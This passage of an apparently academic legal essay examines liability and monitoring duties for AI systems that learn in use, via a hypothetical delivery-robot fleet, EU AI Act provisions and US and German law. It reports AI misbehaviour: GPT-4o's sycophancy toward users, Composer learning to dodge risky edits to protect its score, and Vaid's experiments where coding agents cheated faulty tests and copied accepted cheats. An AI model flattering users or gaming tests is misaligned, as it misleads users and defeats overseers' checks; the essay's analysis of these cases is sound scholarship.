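Cofone applies the scale less strictly than this suggests. He compares a self-driving car to a domesticated animal, and would hold the company that owns the driving software strictly liable when it fails, as a dog's owner may be liable for a bite that nobody expected. His reason is that the company can predict and prevent failures more cheaply than anyone else. This is a good reason, but it makes the company liable for some failures it did not foresee. Foreseeability determines the system's category, and liability then depends mostly on that category.

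One could go further and say that anyone who chooses a system because it learns has foreseen, in a general way, that it will behave unexpectedly. Since they hoped to benefit from that behaviour, they should pay for the harm it causes. There is some support for this in *Hughes*, where Lord Carmont, who dissented in the Scottish court, thought that people who leave something tempting near children can't complain that they didn't foresee exactly how it would affect a child's mind. Jurors may also see it this way. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

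Rachum-Twaig's objection is strongest here. If "it may do something unexpected" counts as foresight, negligence becomes strict liability in practice, and a legislature that wants strict liability can enact it openly. Courts can avoid both extremes by using a description of the risk that is just specific enough to identify a precaution. For example, a company can set a minimum distance if its system "may learn to pass people too closely", but its only precaution against "something unexpected" is not to use the system at all.

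California leaves its courts to decide whether learned behaviour was foreseeable. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A committee analysis from May 2025 quoted colleagues who thought the bill would also bar them from arguing that the system had acted unforeseeably. Senators amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), and the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The grocer therefore can't use the robot's autonomy as a defence in California, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would learn.

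### What systems have picked up so far

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that was supposed to learn conversational skills from other people's tweets. Cofone recounts that the company shut it down after sixteen hours, by which time it was posting racist and sexist messages, denying the Holocaust and supporting Hitler. Microsoft published little about how Tay learned, so it is unclear whether users changed its weights or some store of remembered phrases. Some of the worst posts required no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat what they wrote.

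Cofone thinks Tay's behaviour would have been hard to anticipate, and that the law should therefore judge Microsoft differently from a company whose staff had typed the messages. Microsoft's own explanation makes this less convincing. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. So it had foreseen that people would try to misuse Tay, but not the method they would use.

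On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had retrained the model's weights by reinforcement learning and had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These were ordinary users who meant no harm, but users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

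OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, two days after the release, and started restoring the previous version on the Monday. The weeks before the release matter more for foreseeability. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company in this position would find it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, since its own staff had discussed the risk before release.

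Cursor's Composer picked up a habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. This was also a change to the weights of a model in everyday use, and it did little damage.

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments in which no weights changed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code that merely tricked the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

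In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams shared a file showing their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. When the file contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the check had accepted. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

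Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheats at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But in a related experiment, once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

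The evidence that agents carry the habit to new work is weaker. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule 70% of the time, and the others 32%. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that gets into a lasting memory or a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour. Under the definition of post-release learning used here, most of what the experiments measured was temporary. If a business kept the shared file from one project to the next, the file would be much closer to the stored memory that can cause trouble for months.

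The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A good result in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about another, and a deployer that treated the Opus 5.5 result as proof of safety without testing its own set-up would be taking a risk.

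### People who teach a system to do harm

Defendants have a separate argument for cases like Tay's, where users wanted the system to misbehave. A careless company isn't liable if something new and independent, rather than its carelessness, was the real cause of the injury. Lawyers say that such an event breaks the chain of causation. In *Hughes*, Lord Reid discussed an older case in which a man carrying a tea urn let it slip and scalded some children. He agreed that if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, a failure to clear the children out of the way would not have been the cause of their injuries.

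A stranger's deliberate wrongdoing often breaks the chain of causation, but not if it was what the defendant should have guarded against. The workmen in Edinburgh couldn't blame the boys for meddling, because inquisitive children were the reason to leave someone on watch. The same can be true of crimes. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped at night from a camp on an island while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht on the way. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, since one would expect them to escape by boat. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals burned down an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, because it didn't know that anyone had tried to start fires there before.

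In March 2016 Microsoft could perhaps have compared itself to the cinema's owner, although its preparations for abuse would have undermined the comparison. Nobody launching a similar chatbot today could do so, because after Tay a company that lets a system learn from anonymous strangers should expect some of them to deliberately teach it harmful behaviour. Groups of agents may be vulnerable too, since one planted cheater was enough to start the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks.

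Two variations on the robot case show where the maker's and the grocer's liability probably ends. Suppose some teenagers notice that the robots learn from people who step aside, and keep jumping out of the way to make them bolder. The maker and the grocer remain liable, because a minimum passing distance would have prevented this as easily as it would have prevented the robots from learning the habit by accident. Now suppose a burglar breaks into the grocer's office and replaces the nightly update with one that steers the robots at people. This is closer to the case of the falling ceiling, because the missing passing distance has little to do with the injury. The answer may be different if the burglar could do this only because the grocer had left its computers unprotected. The teenagers and the burglar are also liable, though the pedestrian can recover damages from them only if they can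 be found and have money.

The robots also learned from the ordinary pedestrians who stepped aside. Getting out of a robot's way is sensible, so nobody could call it an intervening wrong.

A maker may escape liability if the user interferes with the product itself. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* describes American cases in which the maker was not liable because the user had tampered with a machine's safety features, even though the tampering was foreseeable. If the robot's maker had built in a minimum distance and the grocer's manager had disabled it to speed up deliveries, the maker could cite these cases. They don't help the maker when someone only trains the robot through a feature sold for that purpose.

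For systems that learn from their surroundings, Shrestha would have courts first decide whether the harm came from the system's own judgement or from human design or modification. If it came from the system's own judgement, the court would then weigh whether the maker or the user had influenced that judgement more. Weighing influence is sensible, but the first question forces a choice that doesn't fit the robots. They learned crowding from pedestrians because their maker had rewarded speed, so the harm came from both the design and the surroundings. Courts would do better to skip the first question and weigh how much each party influenced the system's behaviour.

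### What later defendants should have known

In 1947 two men were paralysed after hospital operations. The glass ampoules holding their spinal anaesthetic had been stored in carbolic acid, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody knew at the time that this could happen. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles. He added that hospitals that continued the practice now that the danger was known could hardly complain if a court found them negligent.

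When a system learns a harmful behaviour that nobody expected, the company involved may be excused because the harm was unforeseeable. That excuse is weaker for anyone whose system later causes similar harm, because the first incident showed that it could happen.

| Episode | What changed | Setting | What a similar company should now expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unclear; for some posts, only the conversation | Deployment | Strangers will deliberately teach a public system to misbehave |
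| GPT-4o, 2025 | Weights, with stored memory sometimes adding to the effect | Deployment | Rewarding users' approval can make a model harmfully agreeable, even if trial users like it |
| Composer, 2026 | Weights | Deployment | A model may learn to avoid situations in which it could get a bad score |
| Vaid's agents, 2026 | Only the context | Experiment | Agents that see each other's work may copy a cheat, especially one that a check has accepted |

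How soon a company should know these things depends on its business. A firm that sells teams of coding agents should have read Vaid's study within weeks of its publication in November 2026. A grocer doesn't have to follow computer science, but it does have to read any warning the maker sends. The maker of a learning robot falls in between, but it employs engineers who train systems with rewards, and such engineers have known the boat-race story for years.

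A company's own account of an incident can be especially damaging in a later lawsuit. In its May 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it needed to treat this use with great care. If a later model learned from ratings to encourage a user's delusions, the claimant could show the jury that post as evidence that OpenAI knew how people used the product and how this kind of training can go wrong. The claimant would still need other evidence that the training caused the injury.

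Harm from a learning system can also become foreseeable to its owner while the system is running. Even if nobody could have guessed in the first month that the grocer's robots would crowd people, the log contained plenty of evidence by the fifth. Rachum-Twaig is right that a company may have no basis for estimating the risk when it switches learning on, but the grocer could have measured it a few months later.

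### What would settle the dispute

Rachum-Twaig's claim is partly a prediction that more and more of what systems learn will cause new kinds of harm. A few episodes can't test that prediction, particularly since the famous ones tend to be surprising.

A proper test of foreseeability would need a public record of learned harms that included routine incidents and near misses. Each entry would have to show what the system learned from, whether its weights, memory or context changed, what it had been rewarded for, what harm followed or nearly followed, and whether that kind of harm had been reported before. If nine in ten new entries repeated a known kind, defendants could seldom credibly claim surprise, and courts could keep using foreseeability much as they do now. If new kinds kept appearing as fast as new incidents, that claim would often be true, and many injured people would get no compensation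 under negligence law.

Whoever kept the record would have to set the categories before counting, or the argument about levels of description would start again. The boat in the video game, Composer and Vaid's agents all found ways to score well without doing the job properly. In that broad category, Composer's questions in 2026 repeated a problem engineers had known about for years; they were new only in the narrower category of "asks questions to avoid writing risky code". The broad category is more useful to a court, because an engineer who knows about it already has reason to check how else a system could earn its score.

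## Who must monitor the system, and what monitoring requires

A duty to monitor is an obligation to watch a system in use and act on signs of danger. It does little good if the law gives it to someone who can't see a harmful change or can't stop it. In the grocer's case, nobody was assigned to read the robots' log. The grocer had the log and could have switched the learning off, but only the maker could change what the robots were learning.

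### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates safety and relies mainly on fines. It doesn't compensate injured people, but a breach can help their claims, because a court may treat it as evidence of carelessness or, under the product liability directive, presume a defect. The relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems and fall on the provider (roughly, the maker) and the deployer.

Under *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must design them to prevent "possibly biased outputs" from shaping the data the system works with later, as far as possible. The Act calls this influence a feedback loop. The robots' crowding came from such a loop, because their own edging forward shaped the trips they learned from. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one reason the data a model receives in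 use can stop resembling its training data.

Reading "biased" to mean only unfair treatment of particular groups would be strangely narrow in an article about robustness. Even if the maker won that argument because its robots crowded everybody, it would gain little, since the same article also requires resilience to faults that arise from a system's interaction with people.

Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system that changes substantially must undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A learning system doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined and documented at the first one. *Recital 128* explains that this exception is meant for systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The robots' maker could document that the fleet may learn routes and cornering speeds but may never pass a pedestrian at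 less than 0.8 metres. A fleet passing at 0.3 metres would be outside that plan. If the maker documented only that the robots "adapt their driving to local conditions", almost anything they learned would be within the plan. Assessors should therefore insist on numerical limits, which are useful only if somebody measures whether the system has crossed them.

*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. The Act gives no specific list of data to record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out, so the maker of a delivery robot has to work out for itself that the robot should log its passing distances. *Article 72* requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on how its systems perform. *Recital 155* describes this monitoring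 as key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning.

*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight of the system to competent people, to monitor its operation, and to keep the logs the deployer controls for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If the deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

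These duties would suit the robot case fairly well, but they depend heavily on the maker's instructions and the deployer's willingness to share data. A deployer only has to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions omit passing distance, the grocer might comply without ever checking it. The maker must analyse data that "may be provided by deployers", but this wording doesn't require deployers to provide it.

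The duties also have little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 15 and 26 and the rules that define high-risk systems. These provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Articles 43 and 72 already apply, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they have little effect until the definition applies.

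Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Whether a learned change counts as a design change is unclear. If it doesn't, a system sold in 2027 could keep learning for ten years without coming under these rules.

A delivery robot is probably machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved out of the part of the Act where these duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include those on logs, feedback loops and the maker's monitoring, but not Article 26. Unless machinery law gains a deployer's duty in some other way, EU safety law will require the maker to monitor the robots but not the grocer. If only one of them is to have that duty, the maker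 is the better choice because it can correct every fleet, although the grocer is the one that can take a robot off the street within minutes.

The maker may answer that the robots are not high-risk at all, because the amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, and the nightly learning is there to speed up deliveries. The exclusion does not extend to AI whose failure would endanger people, which is a fair description of software that steers a heavy machine around pedestrians. (The product must also be one that needs outside certification for its health and safety risks.)

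A court would find little official guidance on what good monitoring looks like. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. The others are still in development, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans.

### Duties after the sale in the United States and Germany

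General Motors learned soon after selling its 1953 Buicks that their power brakes could fail. It told dealers to repair affected cars that came in but did not tell the owners, and one of these cars later crushed a mechanic's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the company should have warned the owners.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts turned decisions like this into a general rule, though not every state follows it. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether it knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people who need the warning, and whether the danger justifies the burden of warning them. The robots' maker knows its customers and can contact them easily, so the dispute would be about what it should have known. According to the Restatement's commentary, constantly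 monitoring products in the field is usually too burdensome to require, except for medicines and medical devices.

This made sense for a company that sold toasters through shops and received no information about them afterwards. But a company whose robots already count their near-contacts and connect to its servers for updates could collect those counts at little cost, so courts have good reason to treat it more like the maker of a medical device.

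American law is weaker still on recalls. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a regulator ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The rule is based on the assumption that a recall means bringing thousands of machines back to a workshop. But when Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over their Autopilot driver-assistance system, it fixed them with a software update sent over the air. A maker with a duty to correct dangerous software would still have to pay to develop and test the correction, but the expense of bringing machines back, which was the old reason for not imposing that duty, has largely gone. A warning alone, moreover, protects pedestrians only if the grocer acts on it.

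German courts have demanded more for decades. Under ordinary negligence law, a maker must observe its products after sale, looking for problems on its own initiative as well as evaluating complaints. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a Honda rider who died after a handlebar fairing made by another company destabilised his motorcycle. The court extended the duty to dangers that arise when customers combine a product with other companies' accessories. That reasoning applies well to learning systems. Pedestrians who step aside, like accessories, are something outside the factory that makes a product dangerous, and the maker can find out about them by watching the product in use.

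The duty has limits. In 2008 the same court held that the maker of defective electric care beds did not have to pay to refit them, because a warning was enough to protect their users. The court accepted that a maker might have to do more where customers might ignore a warning and endanger others. A busy grocer with a fleet on public pavements could easily be such a customer.

### Medical AI and changes approved in advance

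By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising such devices. Those on the market are generally locked, meaning they do not learn by themselves. Their makers want to improve them with new data, but applying for permission each time is slow, so the FDA lets a maker include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. The agency proposed the idea in 2019. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* dates the final guidance to 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025.

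A plan must describe the permitted changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, stresses that the maker must set the criteria for accepting a change beforehand. This prevents the maker from choosing a lenient test once it knows how the new version performs.

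The maker of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under an approved plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the update had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The maker kept each patient's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. Before releasing the update, it also had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

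Few makers have used this option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures don't show how often makers later changed a device under a plan, or whether patients were safer as a result.

A plan also doesn't replace monitoring. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database misses gradual deterioration, because a device that slowly gets worse produces no single event that anyone has to report. The robots deteriorated this way, by three millimetres a night.

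Under a similar scheme, the robots' maker would have listed what the fleet could learn, and each night's update would have had to pass a test before the robots used it. The maker could not run a full clinical-style study every night, but it could quickly simulate a few hundred encounters with pedestrians. Such tests can still miss problems, as Cursor's tests missed Composer's habit of asking questions.

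### What competent monitoring consists of

| Part | In the robot case | Who is best placed to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Near-contacts and passing distances with learning switched off | The maker, which can combine figures from many fleets |
| Limits on change | A minimum passing distance, and a cap on how much one update can alter | The maker |
| Measures of drift | Near-contacts per 1,000 trips and average passing distance | The maker builds the display; the grocer looks at it |
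| Incident reports | Complaints and bumps, including those the robots did not record | The grocer collects them; the maker compares them across customers |
| Saved versions | A copy of every nightly update and the data behind it | Whoever stores the updates |
| Power to pause and restore | A named employee who can stop the fleet without asking permission | The grocer, with the maker as a backup |

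Monitoring has to compare the system's behaviour with a fixed baseline. If the grocer had compared each week with the week before, it would have seen passing distance change by about two centimetres and could have dismissed the change every time. The grocer also couldn't have measured the baseline very well, because the robots were already learning in the first month and monthly counts vary by chance. Even without learning, a fleet that averages 6 near-contacts a month may easily have 2 one month and 11 the next. The maker can get a better baseline by measuring many fleets with learning switched off.

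IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better proof would be a named reviewer, defined conditions for intervening, a procedure for escalating problems, and a record of what people did when the system behaved abnormally.

### How many trips before the rise stands out?

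At the safe rate of 2 near-contacts per 1,000 trips, a fleet averages 4 in 2,000 trips. At the final rate of 9 per 1,000, it averages 18. Chance can push a safe fleet's count up to 7 or 8, so the alarm threshold must be high enough to avoid most false alarms but low enough to catch a real change.

The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of each count. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* near-contacts is

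P(*k*) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

Adding up these probabilities shows how well an alarm works for different numbers of trips. Each alarm in the table has less than a 1% chance of going off when the fleet is still at its safe rate.

| Trips checked | Average count at the safe rate | Average count at the final rate | Alarm goes off at | Chance of catching the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
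| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 79% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 13.5 | 9 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 98% |

The grocer therefore needs about 1,500 to 2,000 trips to tell the two rates apart reliably. In practice, near-contacts cluster on busy days, so an alarm would need a somewhat higher threshold or more trips.

When the alarm goes off depends on the size of the fleet and on the rate having risen gradually. Suppose the fleet makes 100 trips a day, the rate rises linearly over 150 days, and the grocer checks every 2,000 trips, or every 20 days. The alarm then has a roughly 50% chance of going off by day 60, an 80% chance by day 80 and a 96% chance by day 100. A careful grocer would most likely have known by the end of the third month and would almost certainly have had seven weeks' warning before the sixth month began. At the safe rate, the same alarm would go off falsely about once in seven years, so the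 grocer can't complain that it would have been constantly investigating false alarms.

Passing distance would have given an earlier warning, if the log recorded it. With 200 passes a day, and distances that typically vary by 0.2 metres around their average, a weekly average is accurate to about half a centimetre, and it was falling by more than two centimetres a week. Comparing the first two weeks would probably have revealed the drift while the robots were still keeping well clear of people.

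On these figures, monitoring is much harder for a small shop. At 10 trips a day, a fleet makes 1,500 trips in the five months. An alarm set at nine near-contacts would have had less than an even chance of going off in that time, because the average rate was well below its final level. The shop could check its log faithfully and still see nothing wrong. If ten such shops had bought the same robots and their fleets were picking up the same habit, the maker could combine the counts and detect it as quickly as one large grocer could.

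### Testing whether learning caused the injury

Saved versions of the robot's software let an expert run an experiment that is impossible with a horse or an employee. The expert loads the version from the night before the accident, recreates the encounter many times in a simulator or with a dummy on a test track, and then does the same with the version from the first night. If the early version keeps its distance and the late one hits the dummy, the difference is what the robot learned. If both hit it, the cause is probably something else, such as a faulty sensor.

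The result will usually be a probability. Suppose the late version hits the dummy in 30 of 1,000 runs and the early version in 5. Then 25 of every 30 collisions, or about 83%, are due to the learning. That meets the English and American standard of more likely than not.

The expert can test the versions in between to find when the habit became dangerous. Testing the middle one shows whether the robots crossed a chosen danger line before or after that night, and each further test halves the remaining period. If the drift ran steadily in one direction, eight tests are enough to cover all 150 versions. The expert could also rerun the nightly updates from the saved data with a minimum distance in place. That would test whether the maker's failure to set such a limit caused the injury, which the pedestrian has to show in a claim for defective design.

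An expert would need a log detailed enough to recreate the encounter, and even then people are hard to simulate, because a pedestrian and a robot react to each other. For an agent with stored memory, the expert would also need its notes as they stood on the day of the incident. A company that releases a new version of a hosted model every five hours produces about 1,750 versions a year, and a claimant has to know which one was running.

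If nobody kept the old versions, courts have several ways to stop the loss of evidence from hurting the wrong person. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. When the goldsmith did not produce the jewel, the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality. Modern courts draw similar inferences more cautiously. Under the American federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. A maker whose robots routinely overwrite the previous night's software would usually avoid that instruction.

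A more useful precedent comes from Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1988 on a returnable lemonade bottle that had exploded and injured a child. Nobody could tell whether the glass had been damaged before or after the bottle left the factory. Because refilled bottles carry a known risk of bursting, the court held that the maker had to check the condition of each one and secure the result. If it failed to do so, it had to prove that the damage occurred after the bottle left the factory. The same rule would suit products that keep learning. A maker that designs a robot to rewrite itself every night, and keeps no copies, should have to prove that the learning was harmless. Applying this rule to the grocer would be harsher, because the grocer can't save versions if the robots have no such function.

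The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. An injured person in the EU generally has three years to bring a product liability claim. If the pedestrian is injured in the sixth month and goes to a lawyer in the ninth, a deployer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the logs from the first three months, including the best evidence of how the robots behaved before they changed. Anyone who knows of an injury should stop routine deletion at once.

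### When no one can both see the change and stop it

In many deployments, one company has the data and another has the power to correct the system. For Izquierdo Grau, the maker's continuing control matters because it allows the maker to correct defects caused by learning. But if the robots learn locally and the grocer refuses to share its log, the maker has no way of knowing that an update is needed, even though it could send one.

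A business whose model is hosted by a provider such as Morph can see the model's answers but not its weights. It can notice customer complaints and go back to an earlier version, but it can't find out what the training changed. Its duty to monitor should therefore cover the behaviour it can see, but not require it to audit the training.

When several systems exchange data, even their owners together may be unable to find the fault. Koch and colleagues warned that identifying a single cause of harm among connected devices may not be feasible, and that the law may need to reconsider who bears the loss. Article 72 partly addresses this problem by requiring providers, where relevant, to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems.

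Privacy law limits what companies can record, but it often doesn't justify failing to monitor. Film of everyone a robot passes is personal data, and EU law requires companies to collect no more of it than they need. Detecting drift takes only counts and distances, which identify nobody. An expert reconstructing an accident needs much more detail, but only about a small number of encounters. The robots could keep full recordings of the few seconds around each near-contact and delete the rest. Even at the final rate, they would keep recordings from at most 9 trips in every 1,000.

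Small deployers need duties they can perform. A shop with four employees won't calculate Poisson probabilities, and a court shouldn't call it careless for that. The court can expect the shop to leave the alarms on, respond when one goes off, pass complaints to the maker and stop the robots if somebody gets hurt. The maker would have to supply the baseline, set the thresholds and combine the data from all its small customers.

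A contract can divide the monitoring work differently. The amended AI Act requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. It requires no such agreement between providers and deployers, which is where the robots' maker and the grocer would need one most. A large maker could therefore write "the customer shall monitor all learned behaviour" into its terms without agreeing to provide any information or technical access.

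Such a clause doesn't bind pedestrians, who never agreed to it. A court deciding whether the maker took reasonable care should ask what monitoring tools the maker gave the grocer. Handing over the daily checks was reasonable if the maker also supplied a baseline, a working alarm and instructions for stopping the fleet, but not if it supplied just a log file that only an engineer could read, because the fleet would then go unmonitored.

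### How much monitoring can the law demand?

The robot case includes exact figures for the cost of monitoring and the risk it removes. Real courts have almost no such figures. To decide what a reasonable deployer would have done, they need to know what share of harmful changes ordinary monitoring catches before anyone gets hurt, how long it takes, how many false alarms it raises and how much staff time it uses.

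Incident reports can't supply the first of these figures, because a change that nobody notices and that injures nobody isn't reported. A better method is to plant changes, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens and record how many the baggage screeners spot. With its customers' agreement, a maker could feed an invented rise in near-contacts into the monitoring displays of a hundred fleets and record how many grocers respond, and how soon, without any robot having to drive dangerously. Detection rates for advanced language models would probably be lower, because harmful changes in what they say are harder to define and measure than a passing distance.

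A court could fairly call a grocer careless for missing the planted rise if nine in ten ordinary grocers caught it within a month. If only two in ten did, the display would more likely be at fault than the grocers, and the court should ask the maker why it built an alarm that hardly anyone notices.

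## What each rule does to safety, use and compensation

A grocer that has to pay when its robots injure someone has a reason to monitor them, and perhaps a reason not to run them at all. Economists have analysed these incentives since the 1970s with a simple model of accidents. It takes the value of an activity and subtracts the cost of precautions and the expected cost of injuries. By this standard, the best rule is the one that leads people to maximise the result.

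The model separates care, which is how safely someone does something, from the level of activity, which is how much they do it. A driver takes care by keeping to the speed limit and lowers her level of activity by taking the train. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, explain that negligence and strict liability can both lead people to take the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly. But some accidents happen even when everyone is careful, and only the party that bears the cost of those accidents has a reason to do less. That party is the victim under negligence and the injurer under strict liability, and no existing rule leads both to choose the right level of activity.

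### The grocer's decision

Suppose the grocer gains 4,000 euros a year by using the fleet instead of another delivery method, not counting the cost of monitoring or injuries. Nobody else gains anything, and for now only the grocer can reduce the risk. Monitoring costs 2,000 euros a year and cuts the expected cost of injuries from 6,000 euros (10% of 60,000) to 2,400 euros (4% of 60,000).

| Choice | Left for the grocer before any compensation | Expected injuries | Result for society |
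|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fleet without monitoring | 4,000 | 6,000 | −2,000 |
| Run the fleet with monitoring | 2,000 | 2,400 | −400 |
| Do without the fleet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, a grocer that didn't monitor would expect to pay 6,000 euros a year in compensation and would lose 2,000 overall. By monitoring, it avoids liability and keeps 2,000, so it runs the fleet. Pedestrians bear the remaining 2,400 euros of harm, and society is 400 euros worse off than if the grocer had not used the robots.

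Under strict liability, the grocer would also have to pay the 2,400 euros. It would then lose 400 euros a year even with careful monitoring, so it would stop using the robots. These figures illustrate Weil's point about the SUV.

The two rules lead to different decisions only if the fleet is worth between 2,000 and 4,400 euros. A fleet worth 5,000 euros runs with monitoring under either rule and society gains 600 euros, so the choice of rule affects only who bears the cost of the injuries.

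Strict liability does worse than negligence when other people benefit enough from the robots. If the fleet worth 4,000 euros in the earlier example also takes delivery vans off the street, and this is worth 1,000 euros a year to the neighbours, the monitored fleet leaves society 600 euros better off. A strictly liable grocer still stops using the fleet, because it pays for every injury and receives none of the neighbours' 1,000 euros. Under negligence, it keeps the fleet running, which is the better outcome once the benefit to others passes 400 euros.

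When the danger comes from learning, the grocer can switch that feature off instead of giving up the robots entirely. Near-contacts would then have stayed at about 2 per 1,000 trips and expected injury costs at about 1,300 euros a year, without any monitoring. Suppose the robots are slower without learning, so the fleet is worth only 1,800 euros. Under negligence, the grocer leaves learning on because it keeps 2,000 euros instead of 1,800. A strictly liable grocer switches learning off and still comes out about 500 euros ahead after paying for the remaining injuries. Strict liability might therefore reduce learning without reducing deliveries.

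In many accidents the victim can also take care, and a rule that always compensates victims gives them less reason to do so. This is a bigger concern for property damage than for injuries, since few people would risk being hurt because they expected compensation. The usual remedy is to reduce compensation for victims who were careless. But the standard model leaves out how a victim's care can affect what the system learns. In the robot case, pedestrians who stepped aside made themselves a little safer, but they also taught the robots to come closer, which made the next person a little less safe. A court that cut compensation for people who stood their ground could make this worse by giving pedestrians more reason to step aside.

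### When only the maker pays

If the maker has to pay for every injury and the grocer for none, the grocer gains nothing from monitoring. It therefore saves the 2,000 euros, runs the fleet and keeps 4,000. The maker expects to pay 6,000 euros a year.

The maker will try to recover this through the price. If it charges every customer an extra 6,000 euros a year, this grocer gives up its robots. A grocer whose fleet is worth 7,000 euros keeps them but still doesn't monitor, because it pays the same charge whether or not it monitors. A better contract would charge 2,400 euros to customers who monitor and 6,000 to those who don't. Monitoring would then save a grocer 3,600 euros at a cost of 2,000, as if the grocer were liable. The maker has to know who monitors, which is feasible if the robots record when somebody opens the log.

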